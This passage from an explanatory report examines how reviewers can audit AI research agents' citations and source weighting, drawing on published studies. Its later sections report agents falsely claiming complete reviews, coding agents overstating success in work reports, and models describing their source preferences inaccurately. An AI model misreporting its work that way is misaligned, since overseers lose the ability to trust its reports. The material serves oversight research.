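Onweller and colleagues score the last step as pass or fail. *CompareDR* (2026), a test for research reports, uses five verdicts: supported, partly supported, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. Its rules don't count a failed download as a contradiction, and if a cited source doesn't support a claim, finding a second source that does won't change the verdict on that citation. The claim may still be true, so the checker records its truth separately. The five verdicts suit confidential work better than pass or fail because a reviewer who has no access to the memo should record insufficient material. Counting that as a failure would penalize the agent for a promise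 the manufacturer made.

### How often citations support their claims

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC ran this check on 14 models using a pool of 130 research questions. An AI model judged relevance and support.

| Model | Link opens | Relevant | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
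| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links opened. All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but their sources supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. The three models with downloadable weights (Pixtral, Llama and OSS-120B) produced a properly cited report in at most 40% of attempts, so their percentages describe only successful attempts.

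Onweller and colleagues tested seven limits on the number of tool calls (searches and page visits) and found that more searching made the sources less likely to support the claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall from 2 calls to 150 was 42 percentage points, while links still opened and pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, because a model with more passages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. An agent that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. With two calls, an agent can cite only a few pages, so the figures for two calls may be based on few citations. The two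 models also differ so much that the results for either one are weak evidence about a third model.

A claim failed if the source contradicted it, if the source didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so these percentages don't measure how often the agents were wrong. The judge may also err, and the only human check was a manual review of 50 to 100 of its decisions. For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each source, roughly two printed pages, so a long filing with the key passage on page 14 could be judged irrelevant. The success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30 questions rather than all 130. All the models ran inside the same purpose-built agent, so the commercial products may do better or worse. The study covered only the public web. A company's internal documents, such as the memo, might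 be easier to cite correctly because there are fewer of them, or harder because they are messier.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to nine commercial search tools and research agents, as they stood on 27 August 2025. For each answer, they made two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marked which sources each statement cited, and the other marked which sources supported it. Comparing the two gives citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement. It also shows which statements no listed source supports, whether or not the agent cited one.

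OpenAI's research agent, then running GPT-5, had a citation accuracy of 79%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements were not supported by any source it listed. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 58%, and 97.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported. You.com's agent never cited two-thirds of the sources it listed. Disclosing a padded list like this can mislead readers, who may take its length as a sign of thorough research.

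The judge in this study was again an AI model, and its verdicts on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper is also inconsistent about the citation accuracy of Google's agent, which is 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table. These problems are too small to explain the differences between the best and worst agents, but they make small gaps between products with similar scores unreliable.

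### Invented sources

An agent can also cite a source that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents and found that between 5% and 18% were dead. To separate invented links from pages that had gone offline, they looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had never saved the page, and 3% to 13% of links met that test. This method miscounts a real page as invented if the archive missed it.

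Google's research agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links at 13.3%. OpenAI's had 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. A stored copy can replace a page that has disappeared, but it can't fix an invented link, because the agent never read the source.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that checks links while the model writes. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier trial, a smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. An operator can therefore remove most dead links with little effort, if the model is good enough to act on the results. Confidential sources need a different check, because no public archive holds the customer memo. The manufacturer's system has to confirm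 that each internal document the agent cites exists and that the agent opened it.

A quotation can be wrong even when its source is real. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared reviews of a 102-article literature by three AI tools. Google's NotebookLM altered seven quotations, and one quotation attributed to an article came from a referee's comment on it. A link check would miss all of these errors. If an agent altered a quotation from the employee interview, the purchasing manager would have no way of noticing, and the employee might face consequences for words they never used.

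### Whether newer models do better

Onweller and colleagues tested models from before the summer of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released several generations. But newer models did not always score higher in the study. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

Studies disagree about how often new language models invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic detail right in only 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, but it answered only about half the time. The Russian science writer Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), describes a Stanford study that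 took 50 well-known quirks of language models from earlier papers and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever invented references.

Both findings can be true, because a model may have stopped failing on the prompts that made the problem famous and still fail on obscure medical papers. An operator can most safely assume that the failure rate depends heavily on the subject and on whether the model is allowed to decline to answer, so a published rate can't replace a test on the operator's own questions.

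There is less evidence on whether real sources support the claims. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer compares its own agent with rivals, scores citation quality at 67 for Claude's research agent with Opus 5, 64 for ChatGPT's with GPT-5.6 Sol and 33 for Gemini's with Gemini 3.7 Flash. These scores aren't comparable with Onweller and colleagues' percentages, but they leave plenty of room for improvement.

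*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, on whether earlier papers had already answered a research question. The systems overstated what the papers had shown, and independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question. The researchers had given the systems the papers, so a failed search could not explain these mistakes.

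When the same systems checked these claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Self-checking is therefore worth the small effort, but 5 of the 14 claims they kept were wrong. An operator that relied on the agent's own check of a confidential source would pass on errors that nobody else could see.

### Where errors start and what reduces them

Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors in three open-source research agents to the part of the agent that made them. They checked the output of each model in the chain against only what that model had received. This separates four kinds of error: the model states something its input doesn't support, relies on input that had no citation, drops the citation, or keeps too few citations to cover what it wrote. The automated check matched human verdicts on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also examined.

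Models that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the top-ranked agent of the three, the model that combined many documents into research notes made mistakes in 71%. Yet the orchestrator, the model that assembles the text, introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, in which the statement matched the input but the citation was missing or incomplete. These claims would look unsupported to a reader with only the report, but a reviewer with the full record could repair many of them by finding the right passage.

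Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets in place of the research notes. The other added a one-sentence instruction not to use information without a citation. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction. The standard errors, which indicate how much these averages vary by chance, were between 3 and 4 points, so gains of about 5 points are encouraging but uncertain. The share of citations that were appropriate rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets, which is firmer evidence for that change.

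The instruction against using uncited information could backfire in confidential work. If the agent has no permitted way to cite the memo, it may ignore the memo or cite a public source that doesn't support the claim. The operator can avoid this by giving every confidential source a code that the agent can cite in the record, and removing the codes from the version that readers see.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, found a similar benefit with a small model that runs on a laptop. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 increased the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. The extra text did not help the model find the right papers, and it still cited only about 40% of those it should have. Together with the fall in support as searches multiply, this suggests that an agent should read more of each source before it looks for another. An operator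 can test that on its own tasks, but should also count what the agent misses, since an agent that stopped after the first filing would cite it accurately but never find the memo.

### How many citations to check

A reviewer seldom has time to check every citation an agent produces, but can check a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If 5% of citations fail, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. A reviewer who checks 60 and finds no failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%.

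More generally, if *n* citations all pass, the limit is about 3/*n*, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 citations. One failure among 60 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. At six minutes each, 60 checks take six hours, which is reasonable for approving an agent but too long for checking each of its reports.

Reviewers can identify bad agents much sooner. The best model in Onweller and colleagues' study had a support rate of 77%. Even at that rate, the chance of 60 citations in a row passing is less than one in a million, and a reviewer would on average find the first failure at the fourth or fifth citation.

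The rule works only if the sample is fair. The reviewer, not the team that produced the reports, should draw the sample and spread it over many reports, because one misread source can cause several citation errors in the same report. The result applies only to that version of the agent and that kind of task. The rule also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If an AI judge misses one failure in five, 60 passes show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

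Reviewers should sample confidential and public sources separately. If the manufacturer's reviewer checked 60 citations to news articles and filings, the results would not show how accurately the agent reads customer memos. A random sample is also as likely to include a trivial claim as a crucial one. The supplier forecast is based on only eight items, so the reviewer should check every claim that could change the purchasing decision and use random sampling to assess the agent's work as a whole.

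### What revealing the sources buys

Revealing sources helps people find errors only if someone reads the sources. Under the disclosure rule in the previous section, revealing sources that nobody opens has zero benefit.

This happens easily even in scientific publishing, where references are public and expert referees read papers before publication. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found 100 invented citations across more than fifty papers, and each had passed three to five referees. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these.

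A quick look at the sources would not have helped the purchasing manager much either. The links would probably open to pages about the supplier. The likely failure is that a page doesn't say what the agent claims, and the manager would notice this only by comparing the two. Readers may trust a report more because it has citations, which the section "How readers respond when sources are shown or missing" examines.

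This strengthens the case for confidentiality in one respect. If a reviewer bound by confidentiality has compared a memo with the agent's claims, that memo can be better evidence than a public article nobody has opened. An operator that can't show its sources could instead publish the results of its checks, which would be more informative to the purchasing manager than a list of titles. For example, it could report that an outside reviewer randomly selected 60 citations to confidential documents and found that all 60 supported their claims.

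It would also require more trust, because readers cannot repeat a check of confidential sources. They depend on the reviewer's competence and independence, and on the operator's honesty about how the reviewer chose the sample. Any sceptical reader can repeat a check of public sources, and an operator that knows this has a reason to do the check properly. The manufacturer should therefore reveal the five public items in any case, since doing so has no downside and lets readers test part of the agent's work for themselves.

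Accurate citations would still not justify the 90%, since the agent may have counted the one wire report three times.

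## Testing whether the agent weighs its sources fairly

Two agents could read the same eight items about the supplier, cite each one accurately, and return forecasts of 70% and 90%. Because their source lists would be identical, a reviewer would have to check how much weight each agent gave each source to decide which forecast to believe. A good first check is whether either agent counted the three articles that repeat one wire report as separate evidence.

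### One wire report counted three times

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the supplier will miss deliveries, divided by the chance of seeing it if the supplier won't. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of missed deliveries, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose 30% of similar suppliers miss deliveries in a six-month period. The starting odds are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. The wire report has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the other evidence combined has a ratio of 2.7.

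| Wire report | Calculation | Odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted once | 0.43 × 2 × 2.7 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Counted three times | 0.43 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2.7 | 9.3 | 90% |

A purchasing manager who would change suppliers at 80% would act on the second forecast but not the first.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent, meaning that each adds information the others don't contain. Accounts from three reporters who each visited the factory would be nearly independent, unlike three websites' reprints of one story.

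Language models seem most easily misled when the copies differ slightly. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes one experiment in which exact duplicates left overall accuracy unchanged, and another in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of diverse documents. News sites often rewrite wire stories a little, so the supplier articles resemble the paraphrases in the second experiment. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reviews research indicating that a model may recognise that items share an origin and still fail to allow for it.

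An operator can build in a check for overlapping evidence. The forecasting agent in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) looks for factors with a common cause and merges them before it updates the odds. It merged factors in 43% of the events tested, and its forecasts became less accurate when the researchers switched the check off. *LEAP* (2026), another forecasting method, groups items that share a source and keeps one from each group.

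Shared origins are harder to spot when sources are confidential. Suppose the employee who gave the interview had also tipped off the customer who wrote the memo, so that the interview adds nothing new. If the agent had given the interview a ratio of 1.8 within the 2.7, the forecast should fall from 70% to 56%. A reader who sees only "a customer's memo" and "an interview with an employee" would think they confirm each other, so someone who knows both identities has to check for overlap.

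### How models rank different kinds of source

An agent can also misjudge a source because of who supplied it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models with downloadable weights on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. The facts were about fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. In each test, two tables disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose an answer. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because many models favour an answer based on its position.

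The researchers first recorded the probability a model gave to answer A when neither table had a source. Then they attached a source to each table and recorded the probability again.

Source preference = *P*(A with sources attached) − *P*(A without sources)

For example, if the probability of A rises from 50% to 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the initial 50% removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The final score is the average over all pairs.

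The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured a fact with a source over one marked "No source available". An operator that deletes the customer's name from the memo before the agent reads it may therefore unintentionally reduce the weight the agent gives it. Replacing the name with a description such as "a customer of the supplier" might avoid this.

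Showing the same social media user's table twice reversed the ranking. All 13 models then favoured the user's table over the government agency's, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when two different users each had a table, but only 6 points when one table named both users. Repeating one person's claim thus had about five times the effect of adding a second person who agreed. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

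Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant and matched the model's behaviour. In 38, or about one in five, it was the opposite of the model's behaviour, so an operator can't rely on an agent's own account of how it ranks its sources. In *Before AI agents act for us*, Omena, Tucci and Kishwar questioned GPT-4o over eight months and got inconsistent answers about which search provider it used and how it ranked results.

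Training can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When a government agency's claim competed with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency, or 21.5 of 29.6 points. The method also worked on kinds of source that the model had not seen in training.

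This fix preserves the model's original preferences, good or bad. It also requires access to the model's weights, which an operator using a commercial agent usually lacks. The experiments were artificial because the models chose between two answers without reasoning first. Adding a "can't be answered" option did not change the ranking in 11 of the 13 models, but an agent that reasons at length might handle repetition better.

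### When a preference for institutions is good judgment

An agent can reasonably give an audited filing more weight than an anonymous post, but the preference is fair only if the sources' records support it. An operator can sometimes measure this. Suppose the manufacturer finds that 40% of the suppliers that later missed deliveries had drawn warning memos from customers, compared with 20% of those that didn't. A memo then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the agent treats the ratio as 1.2, it is underweighting memos.

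The same test can count against an official source. If suppliers in trouble call their deliveries "broadly on schedule" almost as often as healthy ones do, that phrase in a filing has a ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence either way. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) favours primary sources, such as official bodies, for factual political questions, but recommends secondary sources when the primary ones are in doubt. The employee may be the only source who has seen the production line. Schuster and colleagues decline to say how models should rank sources, partly because interest groups can capture institutions.

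How much weight a source deserves also depends on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models recommending papers chose those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. That difference is reasonable, but the models also judged a source differently when its age was given as a number of years rather than as a founding date, which is harder to defend. An operator that replaces names with descriptions should use the same wording for every source.

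A preference for certain sources becomes harmful when it outweighs visible differences in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on live searches for products, hotels and academic papers. The analysis covered pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it disfavoured, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the websites were reversed and 19% when both were neutral.

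Such preferences can start as accurate generalisations. Song and colleagues trained three small models on product choices in which an invented shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of cases even when both products met the request equally well. Using a shop's record is reasonable when nothing else is known about a product, but not when the agent can see that the two are equal. In a separate test of five models, adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in every model, by 3 to 28 points. Before discounting the memo because of who wrote it, the agent should likewise look for the delivery dates that would settle the matter.

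A ranking may also disadvantage a whole country's news sources. In *ChatGPT as journalistic gatekeeper*, Hossain and Ekdale found that ChatGPT assessed Bangladeshi news sources as less credible than American ones. They interviewed the model, so its behaviour may differ from its answers. If an agent is researching a supplier in Bangladesh, a local paper might be the first to report a strike at the factory.

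### Subjects that few outlets cover

An agent can't weigh competing accounts if its search finds only one. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an October study commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that websites aligned with the Russian government promote but mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

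These figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. The study chose subjects the models were likely to struggle with, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Mistral answered yes and named the Russian defence ministry as its source. Claude repeated the ministry's claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports citing the ministry, and no independent confirmation. Ranking government sources above newspapers would have made matters worse here, because the false claim came from a government.

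Citations also didn't show everything the models had read. Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude. Across 34 pairs of answers, the number that used search results from those sites fell from 30 to 1. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other websites may have carried the same claims, so blocking publishers doesn't replace tracing where a claim began.

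A small supplier can also get little news coverage, in which case its own press releases may be most of what an agent finds. The agent should then report, as Claude did with Volnoye, that its sources all lead back to one interested party.

### Partners, favoured outlets and AI-written text

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT favours publishers that have licensing deals with OpenAI. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, reports a small test of 100 news queries. ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has such a deal, in 58% of its answers. It never used the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from its content. But Google's Gemini also used the *Guardian* more than any other outlet, in 53% of its answers, so the deal with OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

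OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) is much larger, covering 129.3 million citations from June 2026. Both companies sell services to marketers. On ChatGPT, cited pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal. Large publishers are more likely to have deals and may attract more citations anyway, so comparing platforms is more informative. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed ones on ChatGPT, but only 45% more on average on other platforms. Google and Perplexity showed no such advantage for their own partners. The study can't show that the deals caused the difference. Even if they did, the reason may simply be that a licence lets the agent read more of a publisher's work.

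Models may also favour the company that made them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models which model they were, sometimes falsely, and the models associated more positive words with that model's company. An operator that wants an agent to assess the agent's own developer should repeat the task with a rival's model and compare the results.

Bias can enter before the agent reads anything. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts earlier findings that search software ranks AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this to training examples in which the relevant documents also tended to be more fluent. The problem is not universal, since an AI judge in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) showed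 no strong preference for documents that a model had rewritten. To catch bias in the search step, a reviewer needs to compare the agent's search results with those of a different search tool, because testing only the sources that reached the agent will miss it.

### Four tests of source weight

A reviewer can learn how an agent weighs its sources by changing the evidence and running the agent again. The agent should normally work from the passages stored in its evidence record, because a new web search could return different documents. However, this method misses a source's effect on what the agent searched for. If a memo about late orders prompted the agent to search for others, those results stay in the record after the reviewer removes the memo. To measure the memo's full influence, the agent also has to repeat its searches without it.

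The simplest test is to remove one source and have the agent forecast again. The reviewer should compare the two forecasts as odds rather than percentages, because the same change in odds can change the percentage by different amounts. Doubling the odds moves a forecast from 30% to 46%, but from 82% to only 90%. Dividing the odds with the source by the odds without it gives the likelihood ratio that the agent in effect assigned to the source.

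Removing a passage can be a misleading test when sources overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) warns that the answer may not change if a copy of the fact remains. When items share an origin, as the three supplier articles do, a reviewer should also replace them with a single article, and then remove all three.

| Evidence given to the agent | Forecast if it counts the wire report once | Forecast if it counts every copy |
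|---|---|---|
| All eight items | 70% | 90% |
| One of the three articles removed | 70% | 82% |
| Three articles merged into one | 70% | 70% |
| All three articles removed | 54% | 54% |

When several articles repeat the same wire report, removing one of them doesn't change the forecast of an agent that counts the report only once, even though the report matters to that forecast. Merging the articles into one is the best way to distinguish this agent from one that counts each copy as separate evidence. If the forecast drops from 90% to 70% when merging removes two redundant copies, the agent was counting those copies as additional evidence.

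Testing every combination of eight sources would take 256 versions of the evidence, or 2,560 runs at ten runs each. Researchers use such combinations to calculate Shapley values, which average the difference a source makes over every order in which the sources could be added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for a few documents, and that a step in the method assumes the documents are independent. Removing each source alone, and then each group of sources with a shared origin, is usually enough.

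*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) proposes a measure that needs less computation. The measure compares how much a model's answers vary in meaning over several runs on one document alone and over several runs on all the documents. In a test on 3,000 wrong answers, each obtained by planting a false document among the five that the model read, it ranked the false document as most influential in 86% of cases. Asking a model to identify the document succeeded in about 82%, so asking is a useful first step when one source is plainly responsible. The measure tracks how certain the model is and doesn't show whether a source raised or lowered a forecast.

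A reviewer can test the effect of a source's identity by swapping the source labels and leaving the text unchanged. Khan and colleagues did this with news stories about 3,855 events, giving models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, while telling the models not to be biased made little difference. When Song and colleagues swapped the website names on pairs of products, models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the favoured website's name. The difference was 9 to 21 points for academic papers.

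A forecast that changes with the source label doesn't prove the agent is biased. The customer who wrote the memo would benefit if the manufacturer went elsewhere, so the agent should give the memo less weight than the same text from a neutral inspector. The clearest test for bias swaps labels that deserve equal weight, such as two newspapers with similar records.

Finally, the reviewer can reverse the order of the sources, which should leave the forecast unchanged. Song and colleagues rotated each list until every item had appeared in every position. Rotating eight sources this way takes eight versions, compared with two for a reversal.

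### Testing sources the reviewer can't read

A reviewer can run some of these tests without seeing the memo or the interview. The operator gives each source a code, the reviewer chooses which codes to remove or reorder, and the operator's system returns only the forecasts.

| Test | Possible without reading the confidential text? |
|---|---|
| Remove a source | Yes |
| Reverse the order | Yes |
| Swap labels | Only if someone with access confirms that the text doesn't contradict the new label |
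| Merge items with a common origin | Only if someone with access identifies the common origin |

For the merge test, the reviewer can remove the memo alone, the interview alone, and then both, calculating the ratio each time. If the ratio for both equals the product of the two separate ratios, the agent treated the sources as independent. The reviewer then only has to ask someone with access to the sources whether they really are independent.

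The results still need protection, because a forecast that falls sharply when the interview is removed reveals that the employee said something damaging. The reviewer also has to trust the operator to run the tests honestly, a problem covered in "Confirming the evidence without revealing it".

### Telling a real effect from chance

The same agent can give different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence that Russia had taken control to stating as fact that it had. A reviewer who had removed a source between two of those runs might have thought the removal caused the change.

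Before changing anything, the reviewer should run the agent repeatedly on identical evidence to measure how much its output normally varies. *Re:CAP* (2026), a study of document search, similarly sets a threshold of 0.42 percentage points for random variation and highlights only the differences above it.

Suppose the supplier forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points from run to run. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points (6 × √2). Removing one news article from the agent that counts every copy lowers its forecast by 8 points, which is too small to tell apart from chance with one run of each version. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.7 points (6 × √(2/10)), and a drop of 8 points is about three times that. Detecting a drop of 3 points would take more than 30 runs of each version.

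Testing many sources makes false alarms more likely. If a reviewer tests eight sources that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>). The reviewer should repeat any surprising result with new runs before telling the manufacturer that its agent is biased.

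## What a reviewer can check from a summary alone

The tests above require the stored passages, or at least a way to run the agent again. Suppose the manufacturer's reviewer has neither and receives only the 90% figure and this summary: "A customer and an employee describe serious delays. Shipping data and press coverage point the same way, though the supplier's filings are more optimistic."

The reviewer can look up the filings and the news and check whether the summary's text fits its forecast, but can't tell whether the customer described one late order or ten, or whether the agent left out a paragraph that would have lowered the forecast.

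Summary-only outputs may undermine scalable oversight. A reviewer who is less capable than the agent, or has less time, can't redo its work and so depends on evidence they can check in small pieces. A summary omits that evidence, and the agent that wrote it also chose what the reviewer would see.

### Why small checks matter

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that plans a conference and claims its schedule has no conflicts. The organiser has no time to check the whole schedule, but can easily check whether Lee, who is listed for two sessions, can attend both. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement chosen at random has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a violation. The model can't change the result by arguing, because the organiser wrote the list of requirements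 beforehand and checks them against fixed records.

In their procedure, the reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by *q* after each passed check. Here *q* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass:

*q* = 1 − *c* × *f*

The chance that the reviewer carries out the check correctly is *c*, and the chance that a correct check exposes a false claim is *f*. One failed check ends the review. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the reviewer accepts the claim only when the value reaches 20 (1/0.05).

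Suppose the supplier report makes 20 claims and the reviewer wants to rule out that five or more of them lack support. If five are unsupported, a randomly chosen claim has a 25% chance of being one of them. A reviewer who makes no mistakes needs 11 claims in a row to pass, and one who gets nine checks in ten right needs 12. At six minutes each, 12 checks take 72 minutes.

A reviewer who has only the summary can question the agent but can't open any claim. Zhang and colleagues treat the agent's answers as clarification, which may suggest what to check next but doesn't add to the evidence value. Letting the agent choose which claims to open would be no better, because it could choose ones that pass.

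The guarantee is mathematical and depends on knowing *c* and *f*. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations only with AI models in both roles, so they have no figures for how reliably people carry out these checks.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

An agent's summary can mislead even when all its statements about sources are true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Each set was short enough for the model to read in full, and the researchers asked the model to explain how it had scoped its review.

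In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw a single line of it. In the reports from those runs, the agent claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time and didn't mention the unread files another 27.5% of the time. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across models. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

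Reports from real use have a similar problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from programmers' sessions with the agents' own records and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Among the cases that users had challenged, the most common fault was overstating success.

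Both studies mainly concern coding agents, and a research agent with eight sources has less to skip than one with hundreds of files. Still, the manufacturer's reviewer couldn't tell from the summary whether the agent had opened the second filing. The independent log recommended earlier would solve this problem, because the operator could use it to report that the agent opened, say, seven of the eight items without revealing their contents.

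### Judges who can't read the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested a situation close to the confidential memo in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They asked judges hard questions, each with two possible answers, about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters that the judges weren't allowed to read. In the debate version, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In the other version, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and advisers could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

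*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as advisers and debaters, and both people and AI models as judges. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Advisers and debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Near 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
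| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Near 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

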